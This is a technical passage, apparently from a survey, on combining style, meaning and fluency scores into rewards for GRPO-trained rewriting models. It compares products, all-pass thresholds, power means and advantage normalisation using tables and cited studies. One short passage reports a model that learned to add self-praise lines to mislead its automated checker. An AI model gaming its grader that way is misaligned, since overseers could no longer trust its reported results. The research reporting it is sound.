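Other rewriting systems, such as STEER and STAMP, also multiply their scores. *AuthorMix* trains a model with GRPO to rewrite literary sentences in the style of a given author, using the geometric mean of a style score and a meaning score as the reward. The style score uses embeddings to measure how far the rewrite has moved from the source's style toward the target author's, as a fraction of the distance between them. It is 0 if the rewrite moves away from the target style. The meaning score comes from a model that judges whether the source and the rewrite each imply the other.

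Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues first trained a separate adapter, a small set of add-on weights, for each of ten authors with plenty of text. For a new author, they freeze the language model and all the adapters, and use GRPO to learn only 128 numbers, which set how strongly to apply each of the four most similar adapters at each of 32 layers.

To find out whether the reward needs both scores, they retrained these mixing weights with each score alone. They also evaluated the results with a second pair of scoring models that had played no part in training:

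| Reward | Style | Meaning | Style, second scorer | Meaning, second scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style only | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Meaning only | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Geometric mean of both | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.88 |

The meaning-only reward led to near-copies, as expected, since it did not reward a change of style. More surprisingly, the style-only reward lowered the style score itself, from 0.15 to 0.11. Thillainathan and colleagues explain that without the meaning score to constrain it, the model generates degenerate rewrites that also lose style.

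That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The comparison covers 20 source–target pairs with only two target authors, Arthur Conan Doyle and Edith Wharton. The second style scorer showed no difference between the style-only and combined rewards. In a separate study, the first style score did not correlate significantly with human raters' judgements of style. The combined reward did keep more of the meaning than the style-only reward, without lowering style under either scorer.

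It is also uncertain how far this carries over to ordinary training, where many more parameters can change. Thillainathan and colleagues used the same reward to train a full adapter for an earlier system, ASTRAPOP, for ten times as many steps as AuthorMix. Across all 100 source–target pairs, the two systems had similar style scores (0.17 for ASTRAPOP and 0.16 for AuthorMix), but ASTRAPOP's meaning score was 0.62, against 0.83 for AuthorMix. A version of AuthorMix whose mixing weights could not be negative did far worse when trained on the same geometric mean. It destroyed the source text instead of restyling it, and its combined score stayed below 0.05 for 94 of the 100 pairs.

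## The all-pass reward: one if every check is met, zero otherwise

Under a product, a large enough gain in one score still makes up for a loss in another. The all-pass reward rules this out. Each score $x_i$ has its own threshold $\tau_i$, and

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_i \ge \tau_i \text{ for every } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This treats style, content and fluency as minimum requirements. A rewrite that misses one of them is unusable however good it is otherwise, and a rewrite that meets all of them is good enough, so a surplus in any respect earns nothing. With every threshold at 0.5, only one of the four civil rewrites earns a reward:

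| | Failed check | Lowest score | All-pass reward | Advantage in a group of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (copy) | Style | 0.05 | 0 | −0.58 |
| B (compliment) | Content | 0.20 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C (balanced) | None | 0.80 | 1 | +1.73 |
| D (broken grammar) | Fluency | 0.30 | 0 | −0.58 |

The update discourages the three failures equally. If C is missing, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

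Any common threshold above 0.30 and up to 0.80 gives the same result. At 0.25, D would also pass, and training would reinforce its broken grammar as strongly as the balanced edit. At 0.85, even C would fail.

Because the reward is always 0 or 1, its average is the share of rewrites that pass every check, and the model is trained to raise that share. Researchers had already used this kind of measure to evaluate finished systems. In *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (2018), crowdworkers rated each rewrite from 1 to 5 on grammar, target style and preserved content, and a rewrite counted as successful only if it scored 4 or 5 on all three. Zhang and colleagues used the same criterion in 2025. The 2018 raters judged each sentence largely by comparison with the others in front of them, so a 4 did not always mean the same quality, and success rates on different datasets are not directly comparable.

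### Rules that resemble it

Taking the lowest score as the reward also stops a strong score from making up for a weak one, but this reward is graded. It ranks D above B and B above A, so a group without a good rewrite still gives the model something to learn. It also keeps rising past the threshold. If all three of C's scores improved to 0.95, its reward would rise from 0.80 to 0.95, while the all-pass reward would stay at 1.

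A product with one binary factor differs from an all-pass reward. The guardrails that Laban and colleagues used are minimum requirements, but among the graded scores multiplied with them, a higher score can still make up for a lower one. Suppose a developer sets a pass mark of 0.5 for style alone and multiplies the result, one or zero, by the content and fluency scores. The copy gets 0, but the compliment gets 0.19 and the attempt with broken grammar gets 0.24. Better fluency can also still make up for some lost content in C.

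Hard thresholds can work badly when the underlying score is graded. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes training language models to give shorter answers without making them worse. When answers are simply right or wrong, multiplying the quality and brevity rewards has the same effect as rewarding brevity only in right answers. With a graded quality score, rewarding brevity only in good answers requires a cut-off. Every cut-off tested produced overly short answers and lower quality than ordinary GRPO, whereas multiplying the rewards reduced length and matched ordinary GRPO on quality. This result doesn't carry over directly to an all-pass reward, because the cut-offs switched a length term on and off inside a sum.

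Some developers apply a minimum requirement only in part. Exceeding the minimum adds nothing to the reward, but other gains can still outweigh a shortfall. *RLDE* (2026) trains a model to improve documents in several steps. When the similarity between one version and the next drops below 0.85, its weighted sum subtracts twice the shortfall. A step with a similarity of 0.75 therefore loses 0.2, which a large gain in readability could offset.

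Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, switched from a graded similarity reward to a threshold. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, to rewrite English sentences so that translation systems translate them badly. Their first similarity reward kept rising as the rewrite approached the original. With this reward, the model made only minimal edits, and its output collapsed earlier in training. They replaced it with a reward of +0.5 for a similarity of at least 0.70 and −0.5 for anything lower.

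The threshold removed the incentive to copy, but it is not a strict requirement. Similarity has a weight of 0.8, so failing the check lowers the reward by 0.8, which a further drop of 0.16 in estimated translation quality can offset. The threshold also didn't completely prevent collapse. The most common word pair in the rewrites appeared 30 times after 2,000 training steps, but after 3,500 steps "high high" appeared 1,965 times. Zogaj and colleagues used the 2,000-step version of the model.

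In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) used a true all-pass reward for a related task, training a model to follow complex instructions, such as a request for five to eight hikes sorted by duration. A second language model checked each response against a list of criteria, and the reward was 1 only if the response met all of them. When the trained model began to add lines like "all instructions are followed" that could mislead the checker, the researchers added two criteria to every list, one against such self-praise and one against unfinished answers. Adding them was easy because an all-pass reward has no weights to rebalance.

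They also compared the all-pass reward with the share of criteria met and with an equal mix of both. On their benchmark, the model trained with the all-pass reward scored 58.1, against 53.6 for the one trained with the share of criteria and 51.4 for the untrained model. The published average for the mix is 55.7, but its three category scores average only 52.8, so one of these figures must be wrong. The benchmark counts a response only if it meets every criterion, which favours a reward defined in the same way. Even so, the share of criteria did better in one of the three categories, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, by 64.4 to 56.4.

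### Three checks for each edit

Ziegenbein and colleagues used an all-pass rule for rewriting in their 2026 system for making online arguments more appropriate. Their earlier system, from *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation* (2024), produced complete rewrites. The new one proposes separate edits that the argument's writer can accept or reject one by one. Language models tend to scatter small, interdependent changes across a text, so accepting only some of them can break a sentence. Human editors more often group related changes into one edit.

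The model receives an argument split into sentences and returns a list of edits. Each edit contains the words to replace, the replacement and a reason, such as toxic emotions or unclear reasoning. Three checks then compare the sentence before and after that one edit.

**Similarity.** The embeddings of the two versions of the sentence must have a similarity above 0.6757. Ziegenbein and colleagues took this threshold from IteraTeR, a collection of 172,692 human edits to Wikipedia, Wikinews and scientific papers. They almost certainly mean that about 99% of those edits score above it, although they call it the 99th percentile and say it admits only edits comparable to or better than 99% of human edits. If only 1% of human edits passed, it would be hard to explain why 82% of the untrained model's edits do.

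**Fluency.** The classifier trained on corrections and their reversals decides whether the edit keeps the sentence at least as fluent as before, so a clumsy sentence may stay clumsy. Ziegenbein and colleagues kept the version of the classifier with the highest precision during training, rather than taking a threshold from human edits, because they considered a bad edit that passes more harmful than a good edit that fails. The classifier rejects about one in five acceptable edits, and such errors add up when an edit has to pass several checks.

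The **edit pattern** check looks only at the form of the edit, not its words. A program converts each edit into a sequence of operations of five types: keeping a word outside the edit, keeping a word inside it, deleting, adding and substituting. A language model with fewer than half a million parameters, trained on the sequences from IteraTeR, measures how predictable the sequence is. The edit passes if its perplexity is below the 99th percentile for human edits, so 99% of human edits pass by design. Human raters gave a very low pattern score to one edit that replaced the phrase "ways to avoid the situation of" with a whole sentence about adoption.

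### From checks to a reward

An edit that passes all three checks counts as human-like. Let $h(e)$ be 1 for such an edit and 0 for any other. The edit reward for a list of edits $E$ is the share that pass:

$$r_{\text{edit}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} h(e)$$

The checks do not cover style. For that, a classifier scores the appropriateness of the whole argument after a program has applied the passing edits and left out the rest. This score, $r_{\text{arg}}$, is 0 if no edit passes. The total reward is a weighted sum:

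$$R = \alpha\, r_{\text{arg}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{edit}}$$

An edit must meet every check to pass, but the reward depends on the share of edits that pass, so a gain in appropriateness can make up for a lower share. Suppose the model proposes four edits, three of them pass, and the argument with those three edits scores 0.60 for appropriateness. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the reward is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.675. Without the failing edit, it would have been 0.80. Even if the failing edit removed the worst insult in the argument, it would get no credit for that, because the classifier scores the text with only the passing edits applied.

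The formula can also give too much reward for a trivial edit. If the model proposes only one edit, such as changing "i" to "I", and it passes, the edit reward is 1. An argument that remains thoroughly inappropriate, with a score of 0.20, would then earn 0.60.

According to the appendix, Ziegenbein and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 in all experiments without tuning it. They say it mainly affects how fast training converges, but they report no results for other values. In their 2024 system, a small change in the weights had a large effect. Those weights traded appropriateness directly against similarity, so $\alpha$ may matter less, but an experiment would have helped confirm this.

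### What the training changed

They trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on 35,537 inappropriate arguments, going through them twice and sampling eight lists of edits for each argument every time. They then tested it on 225 other arguments. To see what each check contributed, they also trained versions with one check, with two, and with none, where the reward was appropriateness alone. All figures are percentages except the number of passing edits:

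| Training reward | Similarity | Fluency | Pattern | All three | Passing edits | Arguments made appropriate | By passing edits alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 82.3 | 65.9 | 93.1 | 54.3 | 960 | 40.4 | 29.8 |
| Appropriateness alone | 66.2 | 48.9 | 89.7 | 31.6 | 449 | 89.8 | 32.4 |
| Similarity check only | 95.1 | 36.6 | 96.7 | 34.6 | 998 | 77.3 | 36.4 |
| Fluency check only | 61.0 | 87.2 | 75.7 | 39.2 | 501 | 78.7 | 37.3 |
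| Pattern check only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 97.5 | 28.1 | 649 | 90.2 | 34.2 |
| Without similarity | 70.0 | 77.4 | 94.2 | 51.1 | 791 | 66.7 | 36.9 |
| Without fluency | 95.3 | 34.8 | 97.5 | 33.3 | 1,112 | 76.0 | 35.1 |
| Without pattern | 92.6 | 83.8 | 89.3 | 70.9 | 996 | 43.1 | 34.7 |
| All three checks | 91.5 | 75.7 | 93.9 | 66.9 | 1,221 | 42.2 | 36.4 |

Training on all three checks raised the share of edits that pass from 54.3% to 66.9%, while training on appropriateness alone cut it to 31.6%. The model trained on all three also produced more than five passing edits per argument, compared with about four from the untrained model, so it did not fall back on one trivial edit for each.

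However, the full version made only 42.2% of the arguments appropriate when every edit was applied, compared with 89.8% for the version trained on appropriateness alone. The untrained model reached 40.4%, just four fewer arguments out of 225.

However, much of the high figure for the version trained on appropriateness alone came from edits that fail the checks. If an author accepts only passing edits, that version makes 32.4% of the arguments appropriate and the full version makes 36.4%, a difference of nine arguments. All the trained versions fall between 32% and 37% when only passing edits count, so the choice of checks mattered much less on this measure.

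Each version with a single check raised the pass rate for that check but lowered it for fluency or similarity. With the similarity check alone, 95.1% of edits stayed close to the original sentence, but only 36.6% were fluent. With the fluency check alone, the pass rate fell to 61.0% for similarity and 75.7% for the edit pattern. All three single-check versions passed the full set of checks less often than the untrained model.

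Leaving out the fluency check reduced the share of passing edits the most, halving it to 33.3%. Leaving out similarity reduced it to 51.1%. But leaving out the pattern check raised it to 70.9%, so the model trained without that check passed all three more often than the full version did. There was little room for improvement on pattern, since 93.1% of the untrained model's edits already passed that check. Leaving it out gave a fluency pass rate of 83.8%, compared with 75.7% in the full version, which more than made up for the lower pattern pass rate. However, the full version produced 23% more passing edits in total. Ziegenbein and colleagues conclude that all three checks contribute, but the evidence for the pattern check is mixed.

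Edits against toxic emotions matter most, but they passed the checks least often. Only 67.8% of the full version's edits of this type passed, compared with about 76% of those for unclear reasoning or spelling. Similarity was around 95% for every type of problem, so most failures were in fluency. Removing a toxic emotion from a sentence usually requires more rewording than fixing a typo.

The overall ranking of the versions depends on which edits are applied. Ziegenbein and colleagues score each version by the geometric mean of similarity to the original argument, the reciprocal of perplexity and the share of arguments made appropriate. When every edit is applied, the full version scores lowest of the eight trained versions, at 0.201, and the fluency-only version scores highest, at 0.253. When only passing edits are applied, the full version scores highest of the eight, at 0.182.

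We can learn little about the reward from comparisons with other systems. The 2024 system with equal weights passed all the checks on 23.3% of its edits, but it was built on Alpaca, an older and weaker model, and a program had to extract the edits from its complete rewrites. Even the untrained Llama model did better than every version of the 2024 system. The equal-weight version also made only 55% of arguments appropriate in this test, compared with 83% in the original test. Ziegenbein and colleagues attribute the drop to the formatting needed to extract edits. GPT-5, given the same prompt and no special training, had a pass rate of 61.8%, slightly lower than the full version's. But it produced 1,683 passing edits, and those alone made 39.6% of the arguments appropriate.

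The same classifiers measured all these pass rates and supplied the training reward, so part of the rise may come from edits that satisfy the classifiers without being better. The experiments also didn't compare the all-pass rule with a product or harmonic mean of the underlying scores, or with partial credit for passing two checks out of three. They varied only which checks went into the reward, so they show that a model needs a reward for both fluency and similarity, but not that an all-pass rule is the best way to combine them.

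### What human raters thought

Ziegenbein and colleagues ran two studies with human raters, who did not depend on the classifiers. In the first, three native English speakers rated 200 edits by the 2024 system with equal weights, the untrained model and the full version, on scales from 1 to 5:

| | Similarity | Fluency | Edit pattern | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 system | 3.13 | 3.48 | 3.75 | 3.97 |
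| Untrained model | 4.29 | 4.38 | 4.21 | 4.42 |
| All three checks | 4.41 | 4.46 | 4.24 | 4.46 |

The full version ranked first in every column, but its lead over the untrained model was tiny, and only the difference in fluency was statistically significant. The pass rate rose by nearly 13 percentage points, while human-likeness rose by only 0.04. The untrained model's ratings were already close to the top of the scale, which left little room for improvement. The raters also agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

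The ratings also don't fit the all-pass view of human-likeness very well. If people judged an edit by its weakest quality, average human-likeness could not be higher than the lowest of the other three averages. It is higher for all three systems, and for the 2024 system it is higher than all three of the other averages. The raters seem to have found many edits human-like despite a flaw that would make the reward zero, which makes sense because people make clumsy edits too.

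In the second study, three native speakers compared four revised versions of each of 100 arguments, two at a time, and chose the one with better overall quality. To produce one of the versions, Ziegenbein and colleagues repeatedly fed each revised argument back to the full model, applying only the edits that passed, until the share of appropriate arguments levelled off after 11 rounds.

The 11-round version ranked first 82% of the time, the one-round version 9%, the untrained model 8% and the 2024 system 1%. The one-round version again beat the untrained model only narrowly, with an average rank of 2.37 against 2.65. Agreement was better than in the first study but still moderate.

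The extra rounds raised the share of appropriate arguments from 36.4% to 62.7%, but similarity in meaning to the original argument, measured with token embeddings, fell from 0.84 to 0.54. By the last round, only 37.5% of newly proposed edits passed all three checks, mostly because fluency had declined.

The similarity check could not prevent this drift because it compares each sentence with its version from the previous round. In round 11, 84.7% of edits still passed, but the small changes had added up to a large one. A check against the original argument would limit the drift, but it might also block some of the later edits that made the arguments more civil, and the raters clearly preferred the result of all 11 rounds. They were judging overall quality as readers, but the people who wrote the arguments might have cared more about keeping their point.

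## How each rule trades one score against another in the policy update

A policy gradient does not differentiate the reward, so a combining rule affects the update only through the rewards it assigns to sampled rewrites. Training therefore does not follow the slope of the harmonic mean or the product to adjust the style and content of an individual rewrite.

Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) call this the score-function method in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*. It works even if the reward is discontinuous, unlike methods that differentiate through the reward, but its gradient estimates are usually noisier when both work.

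In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) train a model to edit molecules and describe the geometric mean as a differentiable version of a logical "and". The formula is differentiable, but their GRPO update doesn't use its derivative. Models can learn even from the all-pass reward, whose slope is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it is undefined.

### What the slopes predict

The slopes do predict which score a small change in the model will favour, provided that its rewrites of a source are similar to one another. Let $x_i$ be score $i$ of a sampled rewrite and $m_i$ the average of that score over the model's rewrites. If the scores stay close to their averages, the reward is approximately

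$$R(x) \approx R(m) + \sum_i \frac{\partial R}{\partial x_i}(m)\,(x_i - m_i)$$

Now put this into the policy gradient. The constant terms drop out, because the probabilities of all possible rewrites always add up to 1 and the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is therefore zero. What remains is

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial R}{\partial x_i}(m)\,\nabla_\theta m_i$$

Here $\nabla_\theta m_i$ is the change in the parameters that raises the average of score $i$ fastest. So each rule acts locally like a weighted sum, with its slopes as the weights. For an actual weighted sum, the formula is exact and the weights are constant.

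The approximation can fail badly when the rewrites differ a lot. Suppose a model responds to the rude post with the compliment 90% of the time and with an unchanged copy 10% of the time. Its average scores are 0.89 for style, 0.28 for content and 0.95 for fluency. At these averages, the product's content slope is about three times its style slope, so the formula predicts that the copy will become more likely, which would raise the average content score. In the real update, the compliment becomes even more likely, because its product is 0.19 and the copy's is 0.05. The prediction is wrong because the product is computed for each rewrite separately, and no single rewrite has the average scores.

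The slopes therefore work well for comparing small variations on one rewrite, such as versions of the compliment that differ by a word or two. To compare a copy with a compliment, we need the rewards themselves.

### One family of rules

The average, the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum all belong to the family of power means:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{x_1^p + x_2^p + \dots + x_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

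Setting $p = 1$ gives the plain average, and $p = -1$ gives the harmonic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, $M_p$ approaches the geometric mean, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity, $M_p$ approaches the lowest score. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses the whole range of $p$ from minus infinity to 1 to combine several objectives in reinforcement learning. *One Ring to Rule Them All* (2026) applies power means to token probability ratios instead of rewards, but its proof that $M_p$ never falls as $p$ rises holds for any positive numbers. So the harmonic mean is never above the geometric mean, which is never above the average.

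If a rewrite scores the same on everything, every power mean equals that score. The power mean of a lopsided edit is thus the uniform score that would earn the same reward:

| | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (copy) | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| B (compliment) | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| D (broken grammar) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

A rewrite that scored 0.50 on each of style, content and fluency would get a lower reward than the compliment under the average and the geometric mean, but a higher one under the harmonic mean and the minimum.

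*BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that ordinary GRPO cannot distinguish two outputs with the same weighted sum. With equal weights, a rewrite scoring 0.71 on style, content and fluency would get the same advantage as the compliment. Any rule that turns three scores into one number creates some ties, but the product and the harmonic mean give these two rewrites different rewards.

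The trade-off rate measures how much of one score a small gain in another makes up for, with the reward unchanged. Take two scores, $a$ and $b$. The slope of a power mean for score $x_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial M_p}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{M_p}{x_i}\right)^{1-p}$$

Dividing the slope for $a$ by the slope for $b$ gives the loss in $b$ that each unit of gain in $a$ can offset:

$$\frac{\partial M_p/\partial a}{\partial M_p/\partial b} = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1-p}$$

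The product has the same rate as the geometric mean. For the compliment, $a$ is its content score of 0.20 and $b$ its style score of 0.98:

| Rule | $p$ | Trade-off rate | For the compliment | Style loss offset by raising content from 0.20 to 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Product, geometric mean | 0 | $b/a$ | 4.9 | 0.09 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | $(b/a)^2$ | 24 | 0.30 |
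| Minimum | −∞ | unbounded | unbounded | 0.78 |

The last column is calculated exactly for a finite change, so its values for the harmonic mean and the product are smaller than the rate times 0.02. Because the rate is high under the harmonic mean, a version of the compliment with barely more content can lose almost a third of its style score and still get the same reward. Under the minimum, its style score can fall to 0.20. Once a rewrite has one very low score, these rules reward the model very little for keeping the others high.

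Gao and colleagues use the shape of these trade-offs to explain why training on an average can sacrifice one property. When a compromise loses more of one property than it gains in another, the average is highest at one of the extremes. They argue that the geometric mean instead leads to a balanced solution.

Which rewrite gets the highest reward also depends on how good the available compromise is. Suppose a model can produce a rewrite with a style score of 0.95 and a content score of 0.25, one with those scores reversed, and a balanced one with equal scores. The balanced rewrite gets the highest reward under the average only if it scores above 0.60 on both. The threshold is about 0.49 for the geometric mean, 0.40 for the harmonic mean and 0.25 for the minimum. The geometric mean therefore rewards balance more often than the average does, but it can still give an extreme rewrite the highest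 reward.

### The all-pass reward as an average product

The all-pass reward is outside this family, but its average, the share of rewrites that pass every check, is also the average of a product. With $Z_i$ equal to 1 if a rewrite passes check $i$ and 0 if it fails,

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}[Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n] = \Pr(\text{the rewrite passes every check})$$

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show the same for models that answer questions correctly or incorrectly. REINFORCE maximises the probability of a correct answer, averaged over questions. GRPO maximises something close to the arcsine of the square root of that probability. Both objectives rise with the pass rate, so they favour the same changes for any one source text, but they weight sources differently. Under GRPO's objective, a small gain in the pass rate counts 2.3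 times as much for a source with a 5% pass rate as for one with 50%.

If the checks are independent, the probability of passing them all is the product of the separate pass rates:

$$\Pr(\text{all pass}) = P_1 P_2 \cdots P_n$$

The all-pass reward trades one pass rate against another at a rate of $P_b/P_a$, just as a product of scores does. Doubling the share of rewrites that pass on style makes up for halving the share that pass on content. This trade is possible only across the model's rewrites as a whole, not within a single rewrite.

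Treating the checks as independent is a strong assumption. With thresholds of 0.5, three of the four civil rewrites pass on style, three on content and three on fluency. If the checks were independent, 42% would pass all three, but only one in four does, because each of the others fails a different check. The joint pass rate is also likely to be lower than it would be if the checks were independent whenever changing the style tends to damage the content. The assumption was nearly right in Ziegenbein and colleagues' 2026 experiment on online arguments, though the three checks there measured similarity, fluency and edit pattern, not style. The untrained model's pass rates multiply to 50.5%, and 54.3% of its edits passed all three. For the fully trained version, the figures are 65.0% and 66.9%.

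In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) treat each score as the probability that an output is good in one respect, meaning that people would prefer it to a reference output. If these judgements are independent for a given output, the product is the probability that it is good in every respect. They compare an output with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.90 to one with 0.45 and 0.99. Adding the raw scores of their reward models, which are log-odds, gives a tie. The products are 0.81 and 0.45, so the balanced output scores 1.8 times as high. They train on the logarithm of the product, which is the sum of the log-probabilities.

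If we read the compliment's scores as probabilities in this way, it has a 19% chance of passing all three checks. A product gives it 0.19 every time. An all-pass reward based on one human verdict per check would give it 1 about one time in five and 0 otherwise. Both rewards have the same average, but with the all-pass reward, training would need many samples to distinguish the compliment from D, whose chance is 17%. A classifier with a fixed threshold always gives the same rewrite the same result, but it doesn't distinguish a content score of 0.20 from one of 0.49, because both fail.

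### The four rewrites under each rule

Applying each rule to the four civil rewrites gives these GRPO advantages. The last column shows which rewrite the update would reinforce most if the group had no balanced edit:

| Rule | A (copy) | B (compliment) | C (balanced) | D (broken grammar) | Most reinforced without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.42 | +0.09 | +1.54 | −1.20 | B (+1.13) |
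| Product | −0.99 | −0.29 | +1.67 | −0.38 | B (+0.85) |
| Harmonic mean | −1.36 | −0.20 | +1.45 | +0.11 | D (+0.93) |
| Minimum | −1.02 | −0.49 | +1.64 | −0.13 | D (+1.14) |
| All-pass | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | None |

Every rule strongly reinforces the balanced edit when the group contains one, but the average also slightly reinforces the compliment, and the harmonic mean slightly reinforces D. D's harmonic mean is only 0.50, but that is still above the group's mean reward, which the copy's very low reward pulls down to 0.47. The product discourages all three failures because the balanced edit's much higher reward of 0.58 raises the group's mean reward above theirs.

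The all-pass row follows from a formula derived in *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) for rewards of 0 and 1. If a share $q$ of the group passes, each pass has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and each failure has an advantage of $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. With one pass in four, these are 1.73 and −0.58. With two in four, they are 1 and −1, so each pass has a smaller advantage when passes are more common.

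Two rules can have the same trade-off rate everywhere and still produce different updates, as the product and the geometric mean do. The logarithm of the product also has a trade-off rate of $b/a$, but it even slightly reinforces the compliment (+0.10) because it stretches the gaps between low rewards. This puts the copy far below everything else and leaves the compliment just above average.

A rule can also act after each score has been standardised within the group, as in *GDPO*. For A to D, the averages of the three standardised scores are −0.01, −0.01, +0.42 and −0.40. This no longer favours the compliment but still treats D as much worse than the copy. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, argue that such averaging still lets a strong score hide a failure, and they replace it with a soft minimum:

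$$A = -\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{-kZ_i}\right)$$

Here $Z_i$ is the standardised score, not a pass or fail. A small $k$ gives nearly the average and a large $k$ nearly the minimum. With $k = 1$, the four rewrites get −0.72, −0.73, +0.42 and −0.87. The three failures get similar values, much as they would under an all-pass reward, but the values are still graded. A drawback of standardising is that a score's influence depends on how the other rewrites in the group did.

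### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a tiny difference between rewards can produce as large an update as a huge one. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that with only two rewrites, the better one always gets +1 and the other −1. The compliment and D have products of 0.19 and 0.17, and in a group of two that gap would count as much as the gap between a perfect rewrite and gibberish.

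Larger groups have the same problem. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trains recommendation models, shows that the squared advantages in a group add up to the same total however small the reward differences are. In a group of eight, an output that scores slightly above seven tied ones gets the same advantage as a single success among seven failures.

Products near zero are especially exposed to this. Imagine four near-copies of the rude post, each with a fluency score of 0.95:

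| | Style | Content | Advantage, average | Advantage, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy 1 | 0.010 | 1.00 | +0.91 | +0.17 |
| Near-copy 2 | 0.012 | 0.95 | −1.58 | +1.32 |
| Near-copy 3 | 0.008 | 1.00 | +0.80 | −1.49 |
| Near-copy 4 | 0.010 | 0.98 | −0.13 | 0.00 |

The products all lie between 0.007 and 0.011, and their standard deviation is more than 170 times smaller than in the group of A to D, yet the advantages are about as large. Under the average, differences in content decide the update, which reinforces the most exact copies. Style decides it under the product, because style differences of a few thousandths are much larger in relative terms than the differences in content. This might start to move the model away from copying if near-copy 2 really is slightly more civil, but if the style classifier's third decimal place is noise, the update is just as large but in a random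 direction.

Weighted sums can have the same problem for a different reason. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that when one score rises as another falls, the changes can cancel in the sum and shrink its standard deviation towards zero. Style and content scores often move in opposite directions, so rewriting models are likely to produce groups of outputs with nearly equal rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the squared error of the GRPO update. Other things equal, this bound doubles each time the reward variance halves.

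The all-pass reward largely avoids this, because any two different rewards are a full point apart. In a group of eight with at least one pass and one failure, the largest possible standard deviation is about 1.5 times the smallest. Developers often add a small constant to the standard deviation before dividing, but this helps only if the constant is large enough. A constant of 0.0001 would shrink the product's advantages for the near-copies by only 8%.

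A more direct remedy is to skip the division and use the reward minus the group's mean reward, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. Under the product, the largest advantage among the near-copies would then be 0.002 in absolute value, compared with 0.33 for the balanced edit in its group. That limits the effect of noise, but a model stuck on copying would also learn very slowly from the product. Averaging the scores gives a much smaller reduction, from 0.13 to 0.01.

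Dividing by the group's standard deviation also matters for all-pass rewards. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that the GRPO update for 0/1 rewards equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between two average directions, one that makes the passes more likely and one that makes the failures more likely. Without the division, the multiplier is the standard deviation squared. If one rewrite in 64 passes, the division makes the update a quarter as strong as in an evenly split group with the same difference in directions. Without the division, it is only 6% as strong. Using success rates on 215,608 maths problems, they calculate that very easy and very hard problems supply 24.7% of the training signal with the division and 13.9% without it.

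Results differ on whether removing the division helps. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the product of a quality score and a diversity score. Removing the division raised its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of response quality, from 51.6% to 55.2%, and the number of meaningfully different answers per prompt from 3.35 to 5.49. Its creative-writing score fell from 69.7 to 68.8, well within the margin of error. They argue that the division amplifies noise when graded rewards are close together, and they found that it made little difference on maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards. In *GDPO*'s tool-use experiments, however, a model trained on a sum without the division learned to make correct calls about as well as one trained with it, but failed to learn the required format.

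## When a reward gives no signal: sparsity and partial credit

If every rewrite in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero, whether or not the update divides by the standard deviation, and the group gives no training signal. Such groups are the main drawback of the all-pass reward. They are common early in training, when no rewrite passes every check, and late in training, when every rewrite does.

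Suppose each rewrite of a source text passes every check with probability $p$, independently of the other rewrites in its group. All $G$ rewrites fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, and all pass with probability $p^G$. Otherwise the group contains both a pass and a failure, so the probability that it carries a signal is

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

For small $p$ this is close to $Gp$. If the three checks are independent, $p$ is the product of their pass rates:

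| Pass rate on each of three checks | $p$ | Groups of eight that carry a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.008 | 6% |
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 66% |
| 0.80 | 0.512 | 99% |
| 0.95 | 0.857 | 71% |
| 0.99 | 0.970 | 21% |

A model that passes each check half the time can learn from about two-thirds of its groups, but one that passes each check a fifth of the time can learn from only 6%. Losing groups at high pass rates matters less, because the model has little left to learn.

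### Correlated checks and uneven sources

Changing the style of a text often damages its content, so the checks may not be independent. Suppose style, content and fluency each have a pass rate of 0.5, and only fluency is independent of the other two. The share of rewrites that pass on both style and content can then be anything from 0 to 0.5:

| Pass on both style and content | $p$ | Groups of eight that carry a signal |
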